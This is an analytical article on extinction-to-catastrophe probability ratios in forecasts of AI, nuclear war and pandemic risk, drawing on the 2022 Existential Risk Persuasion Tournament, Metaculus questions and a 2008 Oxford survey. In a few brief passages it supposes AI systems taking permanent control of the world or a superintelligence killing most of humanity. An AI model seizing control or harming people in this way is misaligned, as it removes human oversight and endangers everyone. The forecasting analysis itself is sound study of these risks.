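# Extinction-to-catastrophe probability ratios for AI, pandemics and nuclear war in forecasts

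## What is the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, and when can it be read off a forecast?

The extinction-to-catastrophe ratio of a danger such as nuclear war is the probability that it will cause human extinction, divided by the probability that it will cause a global catastrophe. The ratio is an estimate of the share of such catastrophes that would leave nobody or almost nobody alive. Forecasters of global risks seldom state it and usually give the two probabilities separately. A reader who looks at only one probability can misjudge how two dangers compare.

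The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported that the superforecasters among them (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave nuclear weapons a median 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the 2.13% they gave AI. For extinction, though, their medians were 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI, which makes AI about five times as likely to end humanity. These forecasts are consistent if a catastrophe caused by AI is roughly ten times as likely to kill everyone as one caused by nuclear weapons. The forecasters didn't have to estimate that difference directly, but their extinction-to-catastrophe ratios show it.

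### The forecasters and the terms

Superforecasters are known for their accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as accurate "over short time horizons", which in practice means two years or less. The institute also recruited domain experts, who specialise in the risks at issue, and had analysts review applicants' publications and work histories to decide who qualified. The domain experts' medians for AI come from about 30 AI specialists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk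 Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered three years at most, while the forecasts that matter for the ratio run to 2100.

Unless stated otherwise, a catastrophe here is an event that kills more than 10% of living humans within five years. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the term has no single precise definition, and that one well-known proposal requires only 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it meets that standard but falls well short of the 10% one. A lower threshold includes more disasters that humanity would easily survive, which raises the probability of catastrophe and so lowers the ratio, even if the estimated probability of extinction stays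 the same.

In the XPT, extinction means the end of humanity or a fall in world population below 5,000. The top category in forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, is much looser. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary by the person who devised the Metaculus questions, defines it as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25. The summary labels this "(near) extinction", but "near extinction" is more accurate because up to 5% of the population could survive.

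An existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. Hadshar quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which also covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent loss of human control. The popular shorthand p(doom), a person's guess at the chance that AI ends in disaster, can be just as broad but has no agreed definition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. A p(doom) can't be used as the ratio's numerator until the person who gave it explains which they meant.

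Both probabilities must also concern the same cause, with the same rule for attributing deaths to it. The XPT's nuclear question attributed deaths to nuclear weapons if they would have been extremely unlikely without them, so deaths from famine after a nuclear winter counted along with those from the blasts. For AI, Metaculus requires the catastrophe to result "principally from the deployment" of AI systems, as quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. If a pandemic then killed the survivors, one forecaster might attribute the extinction to nuclear war and another to disease, which alone would make their ratios for nuclear war differ.

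### How far a catastrophe is from extinction

A catastrophe at the 10% threshold is far from extinction, although the word suggests something close to it. Losing 10% of about 8 billion people would leave 7.2 billion, roughly the population of the early 2010s. Losing 95% would leave 400 million, about as many as were alive in the fifteenth century. The population would then have to shrink by a further factor of 80,000 to reach the XPT's extinction threshold of 5,000.

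In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez tried to estimate the number of survivors below which those left after a disaster would be more likely than not to die out. Her tentative best guess is between 8,000 and 80,000.

| Threshold | Share of 8 billion dead | Survivors | Population divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 7.2 billion | 1.1 |
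| Near extinction (Metaculus) | 95% | 400 million | 20 |
| Rodriguez's turning point | 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Extinction (XPT) | 99.99994% | 5,000 | 1.6 million |

On this scale, near extinction is much closer to catastrophe than to extinction, and forecasters seem to treat it that way. Metaculus users gave a 37% chance that the population would be under 400 million fifty years after a nuclear conflict with more than 1,000 detonations. In Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct*, 57 forecasters put the chance of extinction over the same fifty years at 4%. The ratio can therefore be several times higher with near extinction as the numerator than with extinction, even for the same danger and similar opinions about it.

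### The formula and its condition

The ratio is a conditional probability: the chance of one event on the assumption that another occurs. Write C for a catastrophe from some source by a given date, and E for extinction from that source by the same date. By definition,

P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C).

If every extinction is also a catastrophe, then "E and C" is the same event as E, and the formula becomes

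P(E | C) = P(E) / P(C).

This shorter version needs only the two numbers that forecasters publish. It can also be rearranged to give the probability of extinction, which equals the probability of catastrophe times the ratio. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe the general method of estimating the probability of an unprecedented event by multiplying the conditional probabilities along the chain of events that leads to it. They also warn that published estimates of "existential" risk refer to different levels of severity, and multiplying probabilities with mismatched severity levels gives a meaningless product.

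In an invented example, the rest of this century could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. Danger X causes a catastrophe in 100 of them, and in 10 of those 100 it kills everyone before 2100. The probability of catastrophe is 10%, the probability of extinction is 1%, and the ratio is 10%. Danger Y causes a catastrophe in only 20 of the 1,000 but kills everyone in 10 of those 20. Its ratio is 50%, five times as high, even though Y is exactly as likely as X to cause human extinction.

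A high ratio doesn't make a danger probable. Asteroids big enough to kill everybody would have a ratio of 100%, but people could still reasonably ignore them if one struck only once in a hundred million years. The ratio measures how likely a catastrophe is to cause extinction if it happens, so ranking dangers by their chance of extinction also requires an estimate of how likely each catastrophe is.

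### Where the division goes wrong

The condition fails if humanity can die out without any five-year period in which the danger kills a tenth of the population. Suppose danger X also causes extinction by slow decline in 2 versions of the century outside the 100 that have a catastrophe. The probability of extinction rises to 1.2%, and dividing it by the probability of catastrophe gives 12%, although still only 10 of the 100 catastrophes end in extinction. With enough slow extinctions, the ratio would exceed 100%, so it could not be the share of catastrophes that end in extinction.

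ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a route of this kind, a disease that causes infertility at extremely high rates. The disease itself might kill no one, and people would go on dying of old age. This hardly matters for forecasts that stop at 2100. A population that never lost 10% of its members in any five years would need almost 700 years to fall from 8 billion to 5,000. Even if no more children were born, far more than 5,000 of today's children would still be alive in 2100, in their seventies and eighties. Slow decline could matter in forecasts over a thousand years. The problem can't arise in the Metaculus series, because the definition of near extinction already includes a 10% fall within five years.

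Using estimates of existential catastrophe causes a more serious problem. AI systems could in principle take permanent control of the world without killing anyone, which would meet Ord's definition of existential catastrophe but add no deaths to the tournament's count. Dividing an estimate of existential catastrophe by an estimate of catastrophe therefore mixes two kinds of outcome, and the result should not be read as the share of catastrophes that kill everyone.

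Deadlines distort the ratio in the other direction. Suppose the survivors die out by 2120 in 5 of the 90 versions where danger X causes a catastrophe but people are still alive in 2100. A forecast of extinction by 2100 doesn't include those five, so the division still gives 10%. That is the correct share of catastrophes that lead to extinction by 2100, but the share that ever do is 15%.

How much this could matter depends on how long extinction takes after a catastrophe. If catastrophes are equally likely in every year from now to 2100, and extinction follows 25 years after each one that leads to it, then about a third of those extinctions happen after 2100 and aren't counted. If extinction takes only months, almost all are counted. This may well lower the ratio for nuclear war relative to the ratio for AI, since famine and social collapse take time. But missing a third of the extinctions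 can't explain a tenfold gap. That would require nearly all the nuclear catastrophes that lead to extinction to happen in the last years of the century, or the survivors to live on for most of it.

One remedy is to extend the observation period beyond the last date for a catastrophe. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), forecasting on catastrophes from miscellaneous "other" risks closes at the end of 2099, but the question resolves at the end of 2124. This allows the full 25 years in which a catastrophe could lead to near extinction.

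### Asking for the ratio directly

That question is also an example of an elicited ratio, because forecasters answer with a single percentage that is conditional on the catastrophe. An inferred ratio, like the one for the XPT, is calculated by a reader who divides one answer by another, separate answer. The two methods should agree in principle, but each has its own weakness in practice.

Eliciting the ratio directly keeps the forecaster focused on the catastrophe and avoids very small numbers. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". That problem fully affects an inferred ratio. If the superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear weapons had been 0.2% instead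 of 0.074%, a difference that few people have any feel for, the ratio for nuclear war would have been about 5% instead of about 2%.

Direct answers aren't stable either. Since 2019, Metaculus users have forecast whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. Their median was 68% when 226 people had forecast (Tamay, *Ragnarök Question Series*) and 45% when 241 had, with a spread from 13% to 86% (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019). One difficulty is that respondents must decide what a typical AI catastrophe looks like. Someone who pictures a hostile superintelligence will give a far higher answer than someone who pictures a failed power grid and a famine. For the matching question about biological catastrophes, the median was 7% among 166 forecasters (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*).

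Whether a conditional forecast gives this ratio depends on its condition as well as its outcome. The 4% for extinction after a nuclear conflict is conditional on 1,000 detonations, not on a particular number of deaths, so it isn't comparable to a ratio conditional on the loss of a tenth of humanity. Metaculus also reverses the conditional in one question, asking whether AI will be the cause if some catastrophe occurs. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports quartiles of 15% and 75% for that question. It concerns AI's share of all catastrophes, so a person could answer 75% while believing that every AI catastrophe would leave billions alive.

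An inferred ratio may not represent any one forecaster's belief. On Metaculus, different people may answer the catastrophe and extinction questions, and a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warns that this can make community forecasts on related questions fairly inconsistent. In the XPT, nearly the same people answered both questions, but the published figures are medians, and the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of individual forecasters' ratios.

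## What ratios did the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produce?

The XPT is a good source of inferred ratios because its participants answered questions about both catastrophe and extinction, with the same thresholds and deadlines for each danger. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says his team spent probably six months on the definitions, because "risk" in earlier AI forecasts had meant anything from annoyance to human extinction. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the AI forecasts predate most of the recent progress.

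### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had either received that label in a 2015 study or come top in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the institute found the experts through advertisements and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. The groups of specialists were small, with about 30 in AI, 14 in biological risks (eight of them graduate students), 13 in nuclear weapons and about 15 in existential risk in general.

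Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the institute merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth the teams saw one another's forecasts and could revise again. Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Each team also wrote a rationale giving the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. Karger puts the total at more than five million words.

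The institute could promise prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so for later dates the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would answer and scored higher the closer they came. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity can still score very well by predicting that superforecasters will say about 0.4% and experts about 3%. Reciprocal scoring helps to identify accurate forecasts only if people who are good at predicting others' answers also judge the risks well. Hadshar reports evidence of such a link for short-range questions but not for long-range ones.

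The main tournament left out catastrophe and extinction from pathogens because the institute's funders worried about information hazards. Their concern was that people arguing over how a disease could kill everyone would write down something useful to an attacker. The tournament's most severe disease questions covered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, and others covered laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths. Participants gave their probabilities for pathogens reaching the 10% threshold or causing extinction in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after, without discussing them or writing rationales. According to Williams, 73 superforecasters and only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, which supplies the published medians.

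### The medians for 2100

In the table, "experts" means the specialists in each danger, so the expert figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens come from different people.

| Danger | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
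| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The superforecasters' medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, the highest ratio on their list, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54, one engineered pandemic in 80 and one natural pandemic in more than 500. They gave asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction. That ratio of 9%, or about one in 12, is half of AI's but well above the one for nuclear weapons.

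The experts' ratios for AI and nuclear weapons differ by a factor of less than four, instead of almost ten. More surprisingly, their ratio for engineered pathogens is a third, slightly higher than for AI. But only seven experts answered on pathogens, so each median is one person's answer, and the medians for catastrophe and extinction may come from different people. This is enough to show that some specialists think a catastrophic engineered pandemic could easily kill everyone, but not to establish whether the ratio is really higher than for AI.

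The AI ratio is also less robust than a sample of 88 superforecasters suggests. Hadshar separately reports the tournament median for the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey. Their median for extinction was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full sample, so leaving out about ten people lowered the numerator by 40%. For the AI experts, the same restriction lowered the median from 3% to 2%. If the superforecasters' catastrophe median stayed at 2.13%, their ratio would be 11% instead of 18%, which is still more than five times the ratio for nuclear weapons.

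*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) gives the main tournament's median probabilities that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 as 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts. Superforecasters therefore expected about one in five of these pandemics to reach the 10% threshold, and one in 80 of those to cause extinction. The experts' figures are about three in ten for the first step and one in three for the second. They gave the two steps roughly the same chance, although extinction requires the pandemic to reach every isolated island and research station. Perhaps some of them had in mind a weapon designed to kill everyone. The same experts thought the second step very unlikely for natural pathogens. They expected one in ten natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity to reach the 10% threshold, and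 about one in 85 of those to cause extinction.

The pathogen ratios also changed between the two surveys. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while their estimates of catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude, so their ratio before the tournament must have been much higher than 1.3%. The biorisk experts' estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens rose slightly. Both groups lowered their estimates for natural pathogens about tenfold. Williams found the same changes among the people who answered both surveys, so dropouts don't explain them. Oddly, these forecasts changed this much although nobody discussed them, while four months of argument about AI hardly changed anyone's mind. The superforecasters may have learned to use smaller numbers from months of practice with very small probabilities, but there is no way to check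 without rationales.

The domain experts' medians rank AI as the most likely of the three human-made dangers to cause extinction, pathogens second and nuclear weapons last. Williams' post gives the biorisk experts' combined estimate of extinction as 1.01%, almost twice the nuclear experts' 0.55%. No single group of experts produced this ranking, since it compares seven biorisk specialists with 13 nuclear ones. It still contradicts Williams' statement in the same post that every group in the tournament, including the domain experts, considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause either catastrophe or extinction. That statement is correct for the superforecasters and for the experts' catastrophe forecasts, which were 3.85% for engineered and natural pathogens together, 8% for nuclear weapons and 12% for AI.

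Participants also forecast the total risk from all causes. In its announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute gives experts' medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, a ratio of 30%, and superforecasters' medians of 9% and 1%, a ratio of 11%. The superforecasters' totals are hard to reconcile with their forecasts for individual dangers. Their forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and causes outside human control add up to about 8% for catastrophe, close to the 9% total, but only 0.47% for extinction, less than half the 1% total. If these forecasts are taken literally, the remaining dangers, such as climate change, would have a ratio of about 50%.

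A more likely explanation is that the medians for individual dangers need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose a third of forecasters fear AI, a third fear nuclear war and a third fear pandemics, and each considers the other two dangers negligible. The median for each danger is then negligible, although everyone gives a substantial total. In the tournament, people who feared one danger tended to fear the others too, so the effect must be weaker than in this example. It is still a reason to treat each ratio as rough, and to give more weight to a tenfold difference than to a twofold one.

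### Where superforecasters and experts disagree

A disagreement about the probability of extinction can be split into a disagreement about the probability of catastrophe and one about the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio. The table shows how many times higher the experts' medians were than the superforecasters'. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Danger | Catastrophe | Ratio | Extinction |
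|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 27 | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Experts thought extinction from AI and extinction from nuclear weapons were each seven or eight times as likely as superforecasters did. On AI, the two groups disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen. Their extinction-to-catastrophe ratios differed only by a factor of 1.4, which is too small to mean much with these samples. Compared with AI, they disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe and more about whether it would kill everyone. In its post on the nuclear forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. For engineered pathogens, the groups' extinction probabilities differed by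 a factor of a hundred, and much more of that difference came from the ratio than from the chance of a catastrophe.

The institute also published nuclear forecasts from several other groups, including 478 college graduates in a separate survey of the public. The respondent numbers in the table are for the catastrophe question.

| Group | Respondents | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Nuclear ratio |
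|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Experts in other fields | 45 | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 7.24% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Public | 478 | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The catastrophe medians differ by at most a factor of 2.5, while the extinction medians differ by a factor of 27. Nuclear experts and experts in other fields both put the probability of a catastrophe at 8%, but the nuclear experts' ratio is almost three times as high. Knowing more about nuclear weapons therefore doesn't seem to have made the 13 specialists who took part more confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war.

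The public's 20% is the only nuclear ratio above the superforecasters' 18% for AI, but it is probably the least meaningful. The public's median probabilities of extinction were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, which look like the answers of people who think in whole percentages and so can only express a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero. The highest nuclear ratio among the tournament's own participants, the general existential-risk experts' 10%, is well below both groups' ratios for AI.

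### Earlier deadlines

The tournament asked about risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the ratios for AI and nuclear weapons rise with each later deadline.

| Danger | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 2% | 3.5% | 7% |
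| Causes outside human control | Superforecasters | 15% | 9% | 9% |

Both probabilities grow with a later deadline, but the ratio rises only if the probability of extinction grows by a larger factor, as it did in the superforecasters' forecasts for nuclear weapons. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by the end of 2030 and 4% by the end of 2100, an eightfold increase. Their forecast for extinction rose 74-fold, from 0.001% to 0.074%. The first deadline was about eight years after the tournament and the second about 78, so a danger with a constant annual risk should be almost ten times as likely by the second.

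Subtracting the earlier forecasts from the later ones gives a rough ratio for each period. The superforecasters' ratio for nuclear catastrophes rises from 0.2% before 2030 to about 3% between 2050 and 2100. Their ratio for AI rises from 1% to about 25% over the same periods. Taken at face value, these ratios suggest that the superforecasters expected catastrophes late in the century to be much deadlier than early ones.

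A rising ratio makes sense for AI because the systems themselves would change. A catastrophe before 2030 would have to come from systems not much more capable than those of 2022, while one in 2080 could come from systems far more capable than people. The timing of the rise fits this explanation. Karger says the AI experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. The experts' ratio had almost reached its final level by 2050, whereas the superforecasters' ratio rose mostly after that. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters also raised their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Anyone who expects such systems much sooner than 2060 has a reason to expect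 the higher ratio sooner too.

The same explanation is less convincing for nuclear weapons, which already exist in large numbers. Arsenals could still grow, and participants listed the spread of nuclear weapons and the effects of advanced AI on nuclear risk among their uncertainties. Another possible explanation is that extinction would come years after the war that caused it. With a five-year delay, only wars in the first three of the eight years to 2030 could cause extinction by 2030, while almost all wars before 2100 could cause it by 2100. If wars were equally likely in every year, this would make the ratio for 2100 about 2.5 times the ratio for 2030, but it is actually about nine times as high. A five-year delay also explains almost none of the rise between 2050 and 2100, when the ratio more than tripled. A mixture of quick extinctions and others that take decades could produce the whole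 pattern, but the medians don't show that forecasters had this in mind.

The rise could also come from how people use very small numbers. A superforecaster who answers 0.001% for extinction by nuclear weapons by 2030, or 0.0001% for extinction by AI, may mean "practically zero", and the ratio would then depend on how many zeros seemed right. The forecasts for causes outside human control count somewhat against this explanation. The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for those causes were 0.0004%, 0.0014% and 0.0043%, almost exactly what a constant annual risk would produce, and the ratio falls. They evidently could handle tiny probabilities with care when they had a record of asteroid impacts to work from. They had no such record for AI and nuclear weapons, so I would give the ratios for 2030 little weight.

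Participants forecast whether pathogens would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030 and 2050, but not whether they would cause extinction by those dates. Biorisk experts' medians for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Clancy converts these into annual risks, which nearly double from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, though he calls this weak evidence because forecasters differed so widely. His economic model assumes that nobody can make a virus capable of causing extinction until technology passes a threshold, around 2037 or 2038. This assumption, not the forecasts, makes the ratio for engineered pathogens rise with the deadline as the ratio for AI does, from zero before the threshold to a positive value after it.

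### Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts

Hadshar also gives AI forecasts from the 20% of each group with the highest reciprocal scores. Their ratios for 2100 are much lower than those of their groups as a whole.

| Group | Respondents | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 4.8% |
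| All AI experts | 30 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Top-scoring experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores thought an AI catastrophe almost as likely as other superforecasters did, but extinction less than a quarter as likely. The top-scoring experts had lower medians than other experts for both outcomes, and the difference was about three times as large for extinction as for catastrophe. If reciprocal scores identify the better forecasters, the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio for AI is probably closer to 5% or 8% than to 18% or 25%.

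But there are other ways to get a high score. People often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. That mistake lowers their scores and removes them from the top fifth, whether or not they are right about AI. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well. They are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts a lot, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

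The top scorers' ratios also vary erratically with the deadline. The ratio for the 16 superforecasters among them is 10% by 2030, 0.4% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, and for the five experts it is 1%, 16% and 8%. These groups are too small to give a reliable ratio of two medians, but both groups' extinction forecasts for 2100 are so far below the overall medians that chance alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

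Hadshar's comparison covers only AI, so it doesn't show how much the gap between the AI and nuclear ratios narrows among the top scorers. If their nuclear ratio were 1.9%, the same as for all superforecasters, their AI ratio would be about two and a half times as high, instead of almost ten times. But the institute reports that the best predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every danger. If their nuclear extinction forecasts fell as steeply as their AI ones while their catastrophe forecasts barely changed, the AI ratio would still be close to ten times the nuclear one.

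## What ratios do other surveys, forecasting platforms and personal estimates imply?

In the XPT, the ratio for AI by 2100 ranged from about 5% among the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers to 25% among AI experts. The ratio is higher in most other forecasts, and in nearly all of them it is well above the ratio for nuclear war. These forecasts are harder to compare than the XPT's because they use different thresholds or give only one of the two probabilities.

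### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire. For each danger, they estimated the chances that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, and everyone before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians. The last column of the table is the median for extinction divided by the median for at least a billion deaths.

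| Danger | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

A billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008 and are about 12% today, so a threshold of a billion deaths is close to the 10% threshold, though it has no five-year limit. The median probability of a million deaths was the same for engineered pandemics as for nuclear wars, and so was the median for a billion deaths. The median for extinction was twice as high for engineered pandemics, so the implied probability of extinction given a billion deaths was also twice as high.

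The AI row gives a 10% chance that superintelligent AI kills at least a million people this century, a 5% chance that it kills at least a billion, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Taken literally, these figures imply that half of the disasters that kill a million people stop short of a billion deaths, and that all of those that kill a billion people kill everyone. The wording may partly explain this. The question excluded disasters caused by less capable systems, and a superintelligent system that had killed a billion people despite human resistance could probably kill the rest. Metaculus' questions cover AI systems in general, so the catastrophes in the denominator include more survivable ones.

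The medians can also be equal even if most respondents didn't hold this view. Suppose five people put the chance of a billion deaths at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and the chance of extinction, in the same order, at 0.1%, 0.5%, 5%, 6% and 10%. Both medians are 5%, so dividing them gives 100%. But only the third person's ratio is 100%. The others' ratios are between 10% and 30%, and the median of all five ratios is 25%.

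Blank answers may have raised the AI figure too. Sandberg and Bostrom left them out, although they suspected that some meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". If people who thought AI couldn't cause extinction skipped that question, the extinction median is too high. The 100% ratio is therefore weak evidence for any particular number. The gap between the AI and nuclear war ratios is more interesting. It is tenfold here and almost tenfold among the XPT superforecasters, even though the 2008 respondents' ratios for both dangers were more than five times as high as the superforecasters'.

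### How Metaculus asks for the ratio

Metaculus users have been forecasting the ratio directly since 2018, in a set of questions known as the Ragnarök series. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay, the user who wrote the questions, combines the answers in two steps:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(any catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe)

P(near extinction from AI) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(near extinction | AI catastrophe)

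The last factor is the ratio, but for near extinction instead of extinction. Users give it as a single percentage, so mistakes in the other factors don't affect it. One such mistake was that the shares users gave to seven possible causes once added up to 132%.

When Tamay wrote the essay, the forecasts implied an 18% chance of a catastrophe this century and a 3.7% chance of one that ends in near extinction, a ratio of about one in five across all causes. AI accounted for about 70% of the near-extinction risk. These figures come from a version of the forecasts that gives more weight to users with good track records, which is also available for two later dates.

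| Danger | Catastrophe, June 2022 | Near extinction | Ratio | Catastrophe, September 2023 | Near extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2.21% | 0.07% | 3% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 0.06% | 3% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 0.11% | 8% | 1.52% | 0.13% | 9% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two dates, and the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe doubled, but the ratio hardly changed. Forecasters apparently came to think an AI catastrophe was more likely without changing their view of how likely one would be to cause extinction. In September 2023, their ratio for AI was about 26 times their ratio for nuclear war, a much wider gap than in the XPT or the 2008 survey.

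The method of combining forecasts probably widened that gap. Tamay explains that the weighted version also "extremizes" forecasts, moving the result further from 50%, when many users with strong records agree. Proportionally, this changes small probabilities much more than those near 50%. If Metaculus raised the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, a 5% forecast would fall to 1.2%, but a 55% forecast would rise only to 57%. The actual adjustment may be smaller or larger, but it lowers the nuclear ratio much more than it changes the AI one. Tamay also warns that the people who worry most about catastrophes may be the most likely to answer.

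### Why the AI ratio fell after 2024

Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the other version, the community prediction, as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It doesn't take track records into account. For AI, this version of the ratio was 65% on Tamay's question in September 2024. A few weeks later it reached the 68% mentioned earlier, then fell to 45% by March 2025 and 30% by late 2025, with 309 forecasters. The ratios for the other dangers were low and steady. Tamay's nuclear question stood at 5% with 196 forecasters in 2025, and the biological one went from 8% in September 2024 to 7% on Tamay's more recent page. The AI ratio therefore fell from about 14 times the nuclear ratio to six times.

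The fall could come from forecasters who changed their minds, from new forecasters, or from the way Metaculus combines the answers. New forecasters can't easily explain the first part of the fall, from 68% to 45%, because only 15 people joined during it. Even if all 15 had answered below 45%, they would have moved an ordinary median by only seven or eight places among the 226 earlier answers. That would have lowered the median to 45% only if hardly anyone had answered between 45% and 68%. Either some of the earlier forecasters lowered their answers, or the extra weight for recent forecasts gave the newcomers far more influence than their number suggests.

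New forecasters alone could explain the second part of the fall, from 45% to 30%. The 68 people who joined between those two readings made up more than a fifth of the total, and earlier forecasts were already spread so widely, from 13% to 86%, that at least a quarter of them must have been quite low. If nearly all the newcomers answered below 30%, an ordinary median would end up near 30%. But Metaculus also announced changes to the automatic withdrawal of predictions in June 2025, between the two readings. If these changes removed many old, high forecasts, the median could have fallen without anybody becoming less worried. We would need the histories of individual forecasts to determine how much each factor contributed.

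The method could still affect the ratios, even though the nuclear and biological ones are steady. If almost everyone answers between 1% and 10%, it makes little difference whose forecasts are included. Answers for AI are much further apart, so changing whose forecasts are included can move the median by tens of percentage points.

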